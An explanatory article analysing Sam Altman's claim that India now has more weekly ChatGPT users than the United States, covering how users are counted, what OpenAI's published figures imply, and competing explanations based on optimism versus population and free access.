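# Sam Altman's claim that India has more ChatGPT users than the United States

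## What Altman said and how ChatGPT users are counted

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Users type or speak a question or task, and it answers with text, pictures or computer code. Most users pay nothing, though OpenAI sells plans with higher limits. In November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive, told an Indian podcast that India had become ChatGPT's largest market by users, ahead of the United States, but he gave no figures.

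The podcast was *Figuring Out*, a long interview show hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Raj Shamani. Press coverage began on 4 November, some of it on lighter matters. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman tells Raj Shamani he misses anonymous coffee shop visits* (2026) is about how Altman's life has changed since OpenAI's success. By 8 November, Guatemala's Prensa Libre had put the ranking in the headline of *Sam Altman y ChatGPT* (2026). A week later, Madhyamam covered it in Kerala, in southern India. The English half of the headline on its *India Beats US in ChatGPT Users* (2026) is about the number of users, but the Malayalam summary puts India first in ChatGPT use, a different claim that Altman did not make.

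Altman linked the ranking to attitudes toward AI, describing Indians as optimistic and full of "builder energy" and Americans as pessimistic. Prensa Libre summarized him as saying more generally that faster-growing economies are more receptive to AI than more developed ones. He also told a story about a young Indian user.

Altman's ranking came without figures, so India's lead could be one per cent or fifty. A narrow lead could vanish in a month or under a slightly different method of counting, while a wide one would survive most changes of method and be a more interesting fact about India. The claim's significance therefore depends on what OpenAI counts as a user, which is not obvious.

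### Weeks and months

OpenAI usually reports weekly active users, meaning accounts or people that used ChatGPT at least once in a given week. Someone who asked one question that week counts the same as someone who used it for fifty hours. The total also depends on how a company defines use, since it can count everyone who opened the app or only those who sent a message.

Monthly active users are the same count over a month, and many outside estimates of an app's audience come in this form. The monthly number is always at least as large as the weekly one, but how much larger depends on how often people come back. Take a month of exactly four weeks, with weekly counts W₁ to W₄ and a monthly count M. Then

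max(W₁, W₂, W₃, W₄) ≤ M ≤ W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + W₄.

Altman announced in February 2026 that India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026). If that number held steady for four weeks, the monthly count could be anywhere from 100 million, if the same people returned every week, to 400 million, if nobody used ChatGPT in more than one week.

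Whether monthly estimates can support a weekly ranking depends on the size of the lead. On arithmetic alone, a monthly lead guarantees a lead in average weekly users only when it is more than fourfold. Return rates probably don't differ between two countries by nearly that much, so a large monthly lead is decent evidence of a weekly one, but a ten per cent lead is not, because a modest difference in how often people return would cancel it.

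The choice of week can also affect which country ranks first, and Altman didn't specify a period. Students are a big part of ChatGPT's Indian audience (TechRepublic credits them with driving its growth), and school and university holidays fall at different times in India and the United States. If the two countries are close, a holiday in one could temporarily reverse their order. An average over several months would smooth this out.

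### Accounts, people and places

OpenAI can see accounts and devices but can't directly see the people using them, and the number of accounts can be higher or lower than the number of people. Someone with separate work and private accounts looks like two users, while a family that shares one login on one phone looks like one. People can also use ChatGPT without logging in. A count of accounts leaves them out, whereas a count of browsers or devices includes them but may count someone twice if they use both a phone and a laptop.

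These errors could change a ranking if their size differs between countries, and there is no strong reason to expect it to be the same. Shared phones are more common in poorer households, which would make the number of Indian accounts understate the number of people using ChatGPT. Second accounts have the opposite effect, and free trials and promotional offers give people a reason to open them. A ranking alone does not show which effect is larger in India.

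A company can assign a user to a country by the internet address of the connection, the phone number on the account or the billing address. These disagree for an Indian student in Texas, or for an office worker in Pune whose employer routes its traffic through a server in Virginia. Such cases are presumably a small share of users, so they would affect which country ranks first only if the two totals were very close.

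### Free and paying users

A paying subscriber is a user who pays for a ChatGPT plan. Everyone else uses the free tier or a free promotional plan, and in India the promotion makes paying subscribers harder to distinguish. According to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a plan at under $5 a month, in August 2025, and then gave a free year of it to Indian users who signed up from 4 November 2025. A count of "Go users" would include these people, but they should not be counted as paying subscribers. The earliest free years were running out just as the *Figuring Out* episode appeared, so the number of Indians who pay may soon rise or fall considerably without a matching change in the number who use ChatGPT.

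OpenAI can now also make some money from people who never buy anything from it, though how much per person is a separate question. Gupta (2026), in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, reported in August that the company would show advertisements to Indians on both plans.

The distinction also affects how widely a finding about Indian users applies. *How India uses ChatGPT*, OpenAI's account of its own aggregated usage data, calls India "one of the largest user bases" and finds that Indians do especially well at adopting advanced features such as data analysis and coding. From this it infers that paying users in India have closed much of the gap between what the models can do and what people get out of them. That inference may not hold for the non-paying majority of the 100 million or more weekly users in the headline number, because people who pay for a tool are more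 likely than most to have learned to use it well.

### Messages

Counting messages measures how much people use ChatGPT rather than how many people use it. One million people who each send 50 messages a week produce 50 million messages, more than the 20 million from ten million people who each send two. But message counts don't reflect the size of each task. A request to translate a word counts as one message, and so does an instruction that sets a coding agent (a program that writes and changes software by itself) to work for an hour. Still, messages per user are a better measure of whether a population has made a tool part of its daily life than the number of people who used it at least once in seven days.

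### Two invented countries

Suppose Country A has 1,000 inhabitants and Country B has 250. All the numbers below are made up.

| Measure | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | 150 | 100 | A |
| Weekly active users | 90 | 80 | A |
| Weekly users as a share of population | 9% | 32% | B |
| Messages per week | 1,080 | 1,600 | B |
| Paying subscribers | 5 | 16 | B |
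| Subscription revenue per month | $25 | $320 | B |

Each weekly user in A sends 12 messages and each in B sends 20. Subscribers in A pay $5 a month and subscribers in B pay $20. Using the same data, A's chief executive could truthfully call A the largest market by users, and B's finance minister could call B the largest by revenue.

Small changes could also reverse A's weekly lead in this example. If 75 of A's users, instead of 90, used ChatGPT in a typical week, while the same 150 still used it at some point in the month, B would lead by week, 80 to 75. A would still lead by month, and nobody would have joined or left in either country. B would also lead by week if 12 of A's 90 users were second accounts and B had no duplicates, because A would then have 78 people to B's 80. Changes this small could not erase B's nearly thirteenfold lead in revenue.

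### What "largest market" can mean

In business, "largest market" usually means the one that brings in the most money, but technology companies often use the phrase to mean the place with the most users. Readers who do not know this will think Altman claimed more than he did. His claim was about users. He did not say that India brings OpenAI more revenue than the United States does, and having more users does not imply it.

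Altman also did not claim that India has more ChatGPT users per head than the United States. India has more than four times as many people, so if the two countries had the same number of users, the American rate would be more than four times the Indian one. India could therefore have many more users and still have a much lower rate. Altman went on to make a claim about a nation's attitude to AI, and for that the rate per head looks like the more natural starting point, though prices and internet access affect it too.

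Altman's earlier statements help clarify whether he meant weekly or monthly users. In August 2025 he told another Indian podcast that India was OpenAI's second-largest market and that "it may become our largest", according to Telangana Today's *Sam Altman says India may top OpenAI’s global markets* (2025). In February 2026 he again ranked India second, citing a count of weekly active users. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, used the same measure in an interview that The Economic Times published on 3 November, the day before coverage of the podcast began. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that Singh ranked India first by weekly active users. Altman probably used the same measure that week, so the most reasonable reading of his claim is that more accounts in India than in the United States now use ChatGPT at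 least once in a typical week, including free users.

Singh made this a little less clear by also calling India ChatGPT's largest "consumer market", which could suggest spending. 杨 takes the phrase from a second newspaper interview. But Singh told The Economic Times that the company's challenge was to turn active users into paying ones and, as EconoTimes points out, did not say how many already pay.

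## Whether the published figures support the claim

OpenAI's published figures make it likely, but do not prove, that India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than the United States. The lead could be narrow or very wide. When ranking the two countries, the company's executives have given the number of users in India only once, in February 2026, and have never given the number in the United States.

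### The record since 2025

On a visit to India in February 2025, Altman said that OpenAI's Indian users had tripled in a year. Mathew's *India is an incredible market for AI* reports the remark from an interview with the editor-in-chief of Hindustan Times. The remark doesn't include a starting number, so the growth could have been from one million to three million or from ten million to thirty. It is also unclear whether Altman meant weekly users, so the remark can't be compared with the later counts.

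A year later, Altman wrote in a Times of India column that India had 100 million weekly users across free and paid plans. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI had reportedly never given a figure for the country before. Within days, OpenAI (2026) repeated the figure as "more than 100 million" when it launched an Indian initiative with the Tata Group.

TechRepublic and India TV both compare India's 100 million users with a world total of about 800 million, which would make one user in eight Indian. That total was probably out of date, because OpenAI announced more than 900 million weekly users in the same month, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. India's share was therefore closer to one in nine.

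Altman still ranked the United States first in February. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* names the two countries as leaders in total users but gives neither count. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director*, still called India the company's second-largest market on 27 June. That is weak evidence about when India moved ahead, because a journalist writing about an appointment would naturally reuse the last official ranking.

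Prabhjeet Singh, the new chief, changed the ranking in an interview with The Economic Times on 3 November. EconoTimes' *ET Says India Has Most ChatGPT Weekly Active Users* (2026) reports that he ranked India first and said its weekly active users had doubled since January. 杨 adds that Singh explicitly placed India above the United States. 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃反超美国，登顶全球最大用户市场* (2026) also notes that he gave no new headcount.

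These reports all draw on the same interview, so they don't confirm one another. Altman's podcast remark adds little evidence, because he and Singh presumably get their numbers from the same internal data. The ranking therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements.

OpenAI has an obvious motive to flatter India by ranking it first, because it wants Indian subscribers, business customers and government goodwill. But Altman told Indian audiences in August 2025 and again in February 2026 that India was second, when first place would have pleased them more. An outright false ranking therefore seems unlikely. It is harder to rule out a ranking that is true only in a favourable week or under a favourable definition.

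### From a doubling to a headcount

India's weekly users have doubled since January, but Singh did not give the January number, and EconoTimes rightly points out that the doubling can't be converted into a headcount without it. The February figure still narrows the possibilities, because it comes only a few weeks after the January baseline.

If the number of Indian users doubled at a steady rate over the nine and a half months from mid-January to the start of November, it grew by about 7.6 per cent a month. At that rate, if India had 100 million weekly users in mid-February, it had about 93 million in mid-January and has about 186 million now. Singh might have been counting from the first or last day of January, which would put the January count between 90 and 96 million. Since OpenAI said "more than 100 million", a range of 90 to 100 million for January is reasonable, which gives 180 to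 200 million in November.

Growth may not have been steady, and a burst of sign-ups between the January and February counts would mean a lower baseline. An executive might well also round an increase of 80 or 90 per cent up to "doubled". The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the January number. It assumes a US population of about 340 million, including roughly 265 million adults.

| Indian weekly users in January (assumed) | Indian weekly users now, if doubled | Share of all US residents needed to match | Share of US adults needed to match |
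|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 160 million | 47% | 60% |
| 90 million | 180 million | 53% | 68% |
| 100 million | 200 million | 59% | 75% |
| 110 million | 220 million | 65% | 83% |

If India had 90 to 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in January, 26 to 29 per cent of the US population would have to use ChatGPT every week to match it.

The adult column matters because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) excludes anyone under 18 from its data on individual users. It counts a user as active if they sent a message in the previous seven days. If Singh's ranking also excludes minors and uses that definition, 68 to 75 per cent of American adults would have to be active users. That would be an extraordinary level of weekly use for one company's chatbot when people can also choose Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude.

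Pollsters could test this directly by asking a random sample of Americans whether they had used ChatGPT in the past seven days. They often ask instead whether people have ever used it, which can only set an upper limit on the number of weekly users. If fewer than half of Americans had ever tried ChatGPT, for instance, the country could not have 180 million weekly users. A high percentage would prove much less, because many people try a chatbot and don't come back.

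### What the world totals add

The claim can also be checked against OpenAI's worldwide user count. That count had passed one billion by 31 July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that on 2 November Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put it at 1.2 billion weekly users. The latest total, which DoNews carried on 3 December, is "more than 1.2 billion".

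The world total therefore rose by about 300 million between February and November. If India went from 100 million to between 180 and 200 million over the same months, it accounted for between a quarter and a third of the growth. That large share isn't a reason to doubt the doubling, because India has more than a sixth of the world's people and started from a low rate of use.

Outside India, the number of weekly users grew from about 800 million to just over a billion, or by 25 to 28 per cent. If American use grew at the same rate, the United States would have needed 140 to 160 million weekly users in February, or 41 to 47 per cent of its residents, to match India in November.

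American growth was probably slower than that. OpenAI found in its June analysis that weekly users have multiplied fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023, and faster in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, schooling and life expectancy. The slower American growth was, the larger the February total must have been for the United States still to be ahead. OpenAI's statements imply only that this total was above India's 100 million, which would equal about 29 per cent of the American population, so they are consistent with a total of 170 million.

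### Outside estimates

The most useful outside estimate comes from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. It found that almost 90 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, which cites the technology publication The Information. The world total matches the one OpenAI announced in February 2026, so the estimate probably describes early that year.

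This fits awkwardly with what Altman was saying then. If exactly 90 per cent of users were outside the United States and Canada, those two countries had 90 million between them, which is fewer than India alone. But "almost 90" could mean 88, in which case they had 108 million, and the United States by itself might have been just ahead of India or just behind. Tracking firms generally work from samples of devices rather than from the app maker's own records, and an error of two percentage points here amounts to 18 million people. So the estimate can't overturn Altman's February ranking, but it does suggest that the American lead was already small. If it was, a doubling in India would have been far more than enough to end it.

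If the United States had just over 100 million weekly users in February and has since grown by about 26 per cent, it now has roughly 126 million. India's 186 million would then be nearly 50 per cent more.

Constantin's description of India as second in June suggests a much smaller gap, if it was accurate at the time. If India's use grew steadily, it had about 138 million weekly users by 27 June. If the United States was still ahead on that date, it had more than 138 million, and India's lead in November could be at most about 35 per cent, or less if American use kept growing. The two estimates conflict, because both can be right only if American use jumped by more than a third between February and June, a period when the world total rose by far less. More likely, India had already passed the United States by June and the press was repeating an old ranking, but Sensor Tower may also have counted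 too few Americans, or India's growth may have come mostly after the summer.

Microsoft's data provide a broader estimate that is less help with this question. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) estimates the share of the working-age population that uses AI in 147 countries and regions. Its method starts with the share of Microsoft's users who engage with AI, based on telemetry, the usage data that Microsoft's software sends back to the company. It then adjusts for how many people in the country have a desktop computer, and scales the result by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop use.

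The result covers all AI tools, so it includes people who use Gemini but not ChatGPT. It is also likely to be least reliable for countries like India, where people mainly go online by phone. The desktop data there cover a small and probably richer part of the population, and the estimate depends heavily on the mobile ratio. If that ratio is 20 per cent too high, the estimated number of mobile users will be too. Web-traffic estimates that count only website visits have a related weakness, because they miss people who use the phone app.

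### How much miscounting it would take

Duplicate accounts, shared logins and misplaced locations can all distort a national total, but whether they could reverse the ranking depends on the true gap. If India has 186 million weekly accounts and the United States has 126 million, about a third of the Indian accounts, and none of the American ones, would have to be duplicates to erase the lead. If the American total is 170 million, 9 per cent would be enough. A duplicate rate of 9 per cent is easy to believe in India, where new sign-ups got a free year of a paid plan, but a rate of one third is not. Shared logins probably hide more users in India than in the United States, which would raise both thresholds.

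VPNs, which route a user's traffic through a server somewhere else, probably inflate the American count more than the Indian one. People in countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, such as China, can reach it through a VPN, and they often choose American servers. If OpenAI locates users by internet address, it would count these people as being in the United States. The size of this effect is unknown, but correcting for it seems unlikely to put the United States ahead.

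The effect of workplace accounts is easier to limit. OpenAI's country-by-country data cover only plans that individuals generally manage for themselves, and Singh's ranking may or may not do the same. DoNews reports more than 9 million paying business users worldwide in February. Even if all of them were American, leaving them out would have lowered the American total by only about 9 million. The Indian numbers OpenAI has announced look smaller still. In February it announced a plan to bring ChatGPT to hundreds of thousands of Tata Consultancy Services employees over several years, along with more than 100,000 licences for educational institutions.

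Age could matter more. Altman says India has more student users of ChatGPT than any other country, and some of them are presumably still at school. A count that excludes under-18s could therefore leave out more users in India than in the United States.

### What OpenAI would have to publish

OpenAI could settle the ranking by publishing average weekly active users for India and the United States, measured over the same three months and under the same definition. It would also need to say whether the count includes minors, workplace accounts and logged-out users, how it assigns users to countries, and how it handles duplicates.

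OpenAI already publishes a good deal of data by country, but in forms that don't show the totals. *From asking to doing* (2026), released in August, was OpenAI's first country-by-country data on how people use ChatGPT, and it ranks 144 countries by messages sent per person. The company updated the underlying series, *Signals individual data* (2026), on 26 October, a week before Singh's interview appeared, and its map also shows ranks. The June charts of weekly users show each region's growth relative to its own level in July 2023, so a region that grew from one million users to ten million looks the same as one that grew from ten million to a hundred million.

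Messages per person cannot be turned into users without more information. If P is a country's population, r its messages per resident and m its messages per active user, all over the same week, then the number of active users U is

U = P × r / m.

Population figures are public. OpenAI ranks countries by messages per resident (r) but doesn't give the values, and the ranking doesn't include messages per user (m). India could rank far below the United States and still have more users, or rank close behind and have fewer if each Indian user sent a great many messages.

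Privacy is a poor reason for withholding the totals. In a February report on how it protects the people in its data, OpenAI (2026) describes releasing figures only for sufficiently large groups and adding small amounts of random noise so that nobody can identify an individual. A national total above 100 million passes any sensible size threshold, and the noise would not visibly change it. A commercial motive seems more plausible, since a count of American users would let investors and competitors work out how much OpenAI earns from each American user.

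*Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) already provides country data under a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt it with attribution. If OpenAI added each country's weekly active users to those files, outsiders could check India's lead every quarter and see whether it lasts once the free subscriptions run out.

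## Altman's explanation: Indians see AI as a chance to build

Altman says India leads because Indians are more hopeful about AI than Americans and more eager to make things with it. He has held a version of this view for more than a year. In August 2025 he told Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, on Kamath's podcast that India seemed to be the large society "most enthusiastic to transform with AI", according to NDTV, and that Indians could use AI to "leapfrog into the future". Leapfrogging usually means skipping a stage that richer countries went through, as millions of Indians did when they bought a mobile phone without ever having a landline. Similarly, a small firm that could never afford a programmer might use AI to write its software.

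By February 2026 Altman was also saying that India could help shape AI. In his newspaper article before that month's AI summit in New Delhi, which Eastern Mirror (2026) summarizes, he called India a potential "full-stack AI leader", meaning a leader in every layer of the industry, from data centres to finished apps. He promised to build AI "in India, with India, and for India".

Vijaye Raji, chief technology officer of OpenAI's applications business, was more specific in October. In Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026), he says Indians often talk to ChatGPT instead of typing, mix Hindi and English in one conversation, and use Android phones on unreliable connections. OpenAI is studying these habits, has added Hindi voices, and may make a version of its products for India. Indians do influence OpenAI's products, but any very large group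 of customers would, whatever they felt about AI.

A former OpenAI employee has seen the same eagerness. Business Today's *Former OpenAI executive returns to India* (2026) reports that Anadkat, who spent nearly four years at the company, found more and more people who want to build ambitious companies from India and its region instead of going to Silicon Valley. Anadkat was about to start a company and was hiring, so would-be founders were probably over-represented among the people Anadkat spoke to.

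### The "idea guy"

Altman's main economic argument is that more people can start a business now that AI can supply much of the technical skill. He told Axios in September that he used to find the "idea guy" ridiculous. He meant someone who has a plan for a company but lacks the technical skill to carry it out, like a person who has a great idea for a song and just needs a guitarist to make it. Axios first heard the argument in the spring, in *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), an onstage talk with the head of the payments company Stripe. Altman said there that he now wants to fund people who deeply understand their users but can't code at all.

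Altman told Axios about a man who used an OpenAI model to write software for one narrow task in a small industry. The man sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month each, or about $25,000 a month in total. Altman said hiring engineers to write it would have cost millions.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If software costs C to make and N customers each pay p a month, then, ignoring running costs, its maker recovers the money after T months, where

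T = C / (N × p).

The table applies this to 50 customers. The $500 price is from Altman's example, and the other amounts are assumptions.

| Cost of making the software | Time to recover it at $500 a month per customer | Time to recover it at $10 a month per customer |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 80 months | 333 years |
| $5,000 | 6 days | 10 months |

Altman was making this case to Americans, but it may be even stronger for India. When software is cheap to build, a product sold at American prices earns back its cost very quickly instead of slowly. Products priced for small Indian shops, which once had no hope of earning back their cost, become reasonable to build. There must be many such products that nobody has made, for particular trades, languages and towns.

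Altman made a related point on the American podcaster David Senra's show in August. According to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访：AI还没有到iPhone时刻* (2026), he said that starting a small company used to take privilege, luck and resources, and that AI would bring the largest small-business boom in history. If so, people who never had those advantages have the most to gain, and India has far more such people than the United States.

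Axios doubts that many people will benefit in this way. It argues that most people are "doers, not dreamers" and don't feel they have the time or the AI skills to start a company on the side. In its experience, AI makes a big difference to only a very small percentage of people. Even one per cent of India's 186 million weekly users would be nearly two million people, but that many keen founders would not show that Indians in general have "builder energy", and would explain very little of India's lead in users.

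### Why Americans are pessimistic

Altman partly blames the AI industry for American pessimism about AI. He told Senra that the people building AI had spent years discussing extinction and job losses but had "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining the benefits or how to reduce the harms, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. He parodied the industry's message as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts".

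People may want cures for diseases and cheaper goods but still resent a future in which a few companies decide what everyone else receives. Altman would rather offer people "more power and personal freedom", including the chance to start a business. This fits his view of India, because people who expect to make things with AI have more reason to welcome it than people who expect only to receive things from it.

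The industry's bad messaging doesn't fully explain the difference between the two countries, though. Indians hear the same warnings, often in English and from the same executives. Altman's explanation works only if Americans have heard more of them or taken them more seriously. That is plausible, but he would need to show it. He has also given such warnings himself. Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, recalls that he has forecast the disappearance of entire categories of jobs, although he has also said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a "job apocalypse".

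Some commentators replied to Altman that the public is uneasy less because of poor communication than because AI companies are asking people to trust them and accept risks. An experiment could help separate these explanations. If poor communication is the main problem, a clear account of the benefits should make a random group of Americans noticeably more favourable to AI, and the change should last. If people already understand what the companies are asking and dislike it, the effect should be small.

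In November, Prensa Libre reported Altman's remark that faster-growing economies are more receptive to AI, which suggests a different cause. India's economy has recently grown by roughly 7 per cent a year and that of the United States by roughly 2 per cent. At those rates, India's would double in size in about ten years, while the American economy would take 35. People who have seen rapid change make their families richer may reasonably expect the next change to do the same. If this is the main reason for the difference in attitudes, better messaging from AI companies won't do much to close it. But India and the United States also differ in the age of their populations, income and much else, so comparing them can't show that growth is responsible. That would take data on attitudes from many countries, including poor ones that are growing slowly.

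### Does high use show enthusiasm?

Altman's explanation has three steps: Indians use ChatGPT so much because they are enthusiastic about AI, their enthusiasm leads them to build things, and what they build makes them better off. The first step is the weakest, because people often use tools they distrust.

The United States shows that a country can use ChatGPT widely without being enthusiastic about AI. Axios notes that polls show most Americans think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Yet more than 29 per cent of Americans must have been using ChatGPT each week in February, when Altman still ranked their country first. India's estimated 186 million users in November are only about 13 per cent of its population. Unless American use has fallen sharply since February, Americans are still more than twice as likely as Indians to use ChatGPT in a given week.

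Altman could still be right about Indian attitudes. Within each country, hopeful people may be more likely to use a chatbot, even though the more hopeful country uses it less. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People who are hopeful about AI | 70% | 35% |
| Weekly use among hopeful people | 15% | 45% |
| Weekly use among everyone else | 8% | 25% |
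| Weekly use in the whole population | 13% | 32% |

People in Country A are twice as hopeful about AI as people in Country B, but they use it at well under half the rate. Slightly more than half of Country B's users are not hopeful about AI at all. Differences in income, internet access or the kind of work people do could produce this pattern. The number of users alone would not show which country was more hopeful.

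People might use ChatGPT without much enthusiasm for AI. Millions of Indian students use it, according to *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Some are surely excited by AI, but others may use it because they have an exam coming and want to keep up with classmates who use it, even if they wish nobody had it. Office workers can be in the same position. EconoTimes reports that Prabhjeet Singh credits the growth to people finding "relevance and deep use cases", but people can find a product useful while fearing what it will do to their jobs.

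New users may come because of a free offer or a new requirement at work, as well as out of enthusiasm. Altman could still argue that growth is a better sign of enthusiasm than the level of use, since India started from a low base. The rate of growth is also uncertain. Raji said in October that twice as many Indians were using ChatGPT as a year earlier, whereas Singh said in November that the number had doubled since January. Both can be exactly right only if India gained almost no users between October 2025 and January 2026, when OpenAI began giving away its Go plan, so one of them was probably rounding. If India's users doubled steadily over a full year, the February figure of 100 million implies about 163 million at the start of November, instead of 186 million.

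A survey in both countries that asked each person how they feel about AI, how often they use it and why would be better evidence for the first step. It would be especially useful to ask whether they would stop if their classmates or colleagues did. If hopeful Indians used ChatGPT far more than wary Indians with similar incomes, jobs and phones, Altman's explanation would be much more plausible.

### From enthusiasm to building

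The second step needs evidence that Indians are making things they would not have made without AI, and that those hopeful about AI are doing more of this. Coding and data analysis are relative strengths of Indian users in OpenAI's data, and Raji calls India one of the company's largest developer markets. But India had a huge software industry long before ChatGPT, so many of these users and developers are presumably professional programmers, who would use a good coding tool whatever they thought about the future of AI. The "idea guy" argument is about people who can't program, so counts of developers don't test it.

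One small piece of evidence counts slightly against Altman's explanation. In February, when India was second in total users, it ranked fourth in adoption of Prism, OpenAI's free tool for writing scientific papers, according to Eastern Mirror. But scientists aren't typical users, and India's rank may reflect the size of its universities more than people's enthusiasm for AI.

American business filings are stronger evidence against the link between optimism and building. Axios reports that Americans formed more than three million businesses in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half in records going back to 2005. Americans can evidently start companies while worrying about AI. AI also can't explain the whole boom, which began during the Covid pandemic, before ChatGPT existed.

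In February Altman said that progress in India depends on "access" to the tools, their "adoption" by schools, clinics and small businesses, and "agency", by which he meant the confidence and skill to use them well. His own plan therefore doesn't rely on enthusiasm alone. OpenAI had recently trained more than 200 leaders of Indian non-profit organizations to use ChatGPT. If people need training before they can do much with AI, a large and eager audience could still produce few builders. Access, the first item on Altman's list, can also raise the number of users without any change in attitudes.

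### From building to gains

To establish the third step, researchers would have to follow the new products and businesses long enough to see whether they earn money, survive and raise incomes. They would also have to subtract what competitors lose. A woman in Jaipur who builds a booking app for local tailors may do well from it, but if AI made the app easy to write, others could easily copy it. Competition would then push the price down, and India would still benefit, but most of the gain would go to the tailors rather than the "idea guy".

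Builders also need customers who are ready to change how they work, and Altman admits that he was too optimistic about this. He told Senra that he had expected GPT-4 to transform the software business immediately when it came out in 2023. It didn't, 虎嗅网 reports, because the economy has enormous inertia. Altman said that he himself still copies and pastes by hand, although OpenAI's own coding agent could change the way he uses a computer. Companies are slow too, he explained according to SiliconANGLE, because they have to change their software, data access and compliance procedures before they can take full advantage of a new model.

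This inertia could help India in one respect, because new firms have no old procedures to replace. Established Indian firms may also be starting to adopt AI more widely. Singh says Indian business customers are going from early trials to large-scale use, according to 凤凰网. But there is little evidence yet on the net effect. Raji argues that AI lets smaller teams build products, and he expects it to both create and reshape jobs. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not studied AI's impact on India's IT services industry, one of the parts of the economy it could affect most.

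### OpenAI's interest in the answer

OpenAI has a large financial stake in India. It is working with the Tata Group on data centres that will start at 100 megawatts and could grow to a gigawatt. Constantin reported that the company hired Singh from Uber in June, and Singh has hinted at news involving UPI, India's instant payment system. According to Ammon News' *India has 100M weekly active ChatGPT users, Sam Altman says*, AI companies in general are looking to India's young population and its more than a billion internet users for growth. Raji told Business Standard that OpenAI wants to connect its consumers, developers and business customers in India so that each group brings in more of the others.

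Praising Indian optimism helps with all of this. Altman has been fairly open about the conflict of interest. In The Singju Post's transcript of the 2025 interview with Kamath, he says a young Indian could build an entire startup far more efficiently with GPT-5, OpenAI's new model at the time, and immediately adds that he is biased. His message to Americans is commercially useful too. Axios, which discloses that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, describes him as trying to sell AI "into a massive backlash".

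Altman's explanation could still be true. If Indians are enthusiastic about AI, OpenAI has good reason to invest in India, and Altman could be praising them sincerely. But he would probably say much the same thing if they weren't, so his statement is very weak evidence that they are. OpenAI's investments are somewhat better evidence because they are expensive, but they show that the company expects a lot of Indian demand, which it could expect even if most of its Indian users were nervous about AI.

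## The rival explanation: population, low prices and free access

A simpler explanation is that India has about 1.45 billion people to America's 340 million, and ChatGPT costs Indians little or nothing, so India could have more users even if Indians were no more hopeful about AI than Americans. 杨, in a report on Singh's ranking, attributes OpenAI's growth in India to its low prices. Others made related arguments before India took first place. exchange4media's *India gave ChatGPT users. Can it now give OpenAI ad revenue?* (2026) describes India as a country enormously valuable for reach but "just not a particularly lucrative one". Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, called India a key market in the "gold rush for the next billion AI users". According to Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push*, AI companies give their services away there to win users from one another and to gather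 data they can make money from later.

These writers mostly try to explain why companies give AI away in India. Population and price are separate explanations, and there is much stronger evidence for population than for price.

### Use per head

If India had 200 million weekly users and the United States had 150 million, about 14 per cent of Indians would use ChatGPT in a given week, compared with about 44 per cent of Americans. Both user counts are illustrative but consistent with what OpenAI has said.

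A country's number of users U is its population N, times the share of people who are online a, times the share of those people who use ChatGPT s:

U = N × a × s.

India had more than a billion internet subscribers when OpenAI announced a free year of ChatGPT Go there, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI offers free ChatGPT Go for one year to all users*. The table is based on two assumptions, that these subscribers are a billion people and that 93 per cent of Americans are online.

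| | India | United States | India divided by United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,450 million | 340 million | 4.3 |
| Share online | 69% | 93% | 0.74 |
| Weekly users as a share of people online | 20% | 47% | 0.42 |
| Weekly users | 200 million | 150 million | 1.3 |

Population is the only one of the three factors that favours India. If India kept its rates of use but had a population the size of America's, it would have 47 million weekly users instead of 200 million. The figure of a billion Indians online is probably too high, since someone with two SIM cards can count as two subscribers. But even if only 800 million were online, a quarter of them would be weekly users, still well below the American rate.

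India is the only country that could have overtaken the United States while using ChatGPT at a lower rate. China is the only other country with more people than the United States, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there. WhatsApp and YouTube also have more users in India than in any other country, and people don't generally attribute this to unusual optimism about messaging or video.

But population can't explain the timing. India had just as many people in February, when Altman still ranked it second, so use per head must have grown faster there than in the United States. This faster growth doesn't require a difference in attitudes either. If 44 per cent of Americans already use ChatGPT every week, that share can only slightly more than double, while India's, at 14 per cent, could grow sevenfold. Use often grows faster for a while in countries that adopt a technology later, because more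 people there have yet to try it.

### Measured rates of adoption

Microsoft estimates that 33.0 per cent of working-age Americans used AI in the second quarter of 2026, ranking the United States 21st in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). This was up from 31.3 per cent in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The average for the Global South, the mostly poorer group of countries that includes India, was 16.2 per cent. India ranked 64th in late 2025, according to *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption*.

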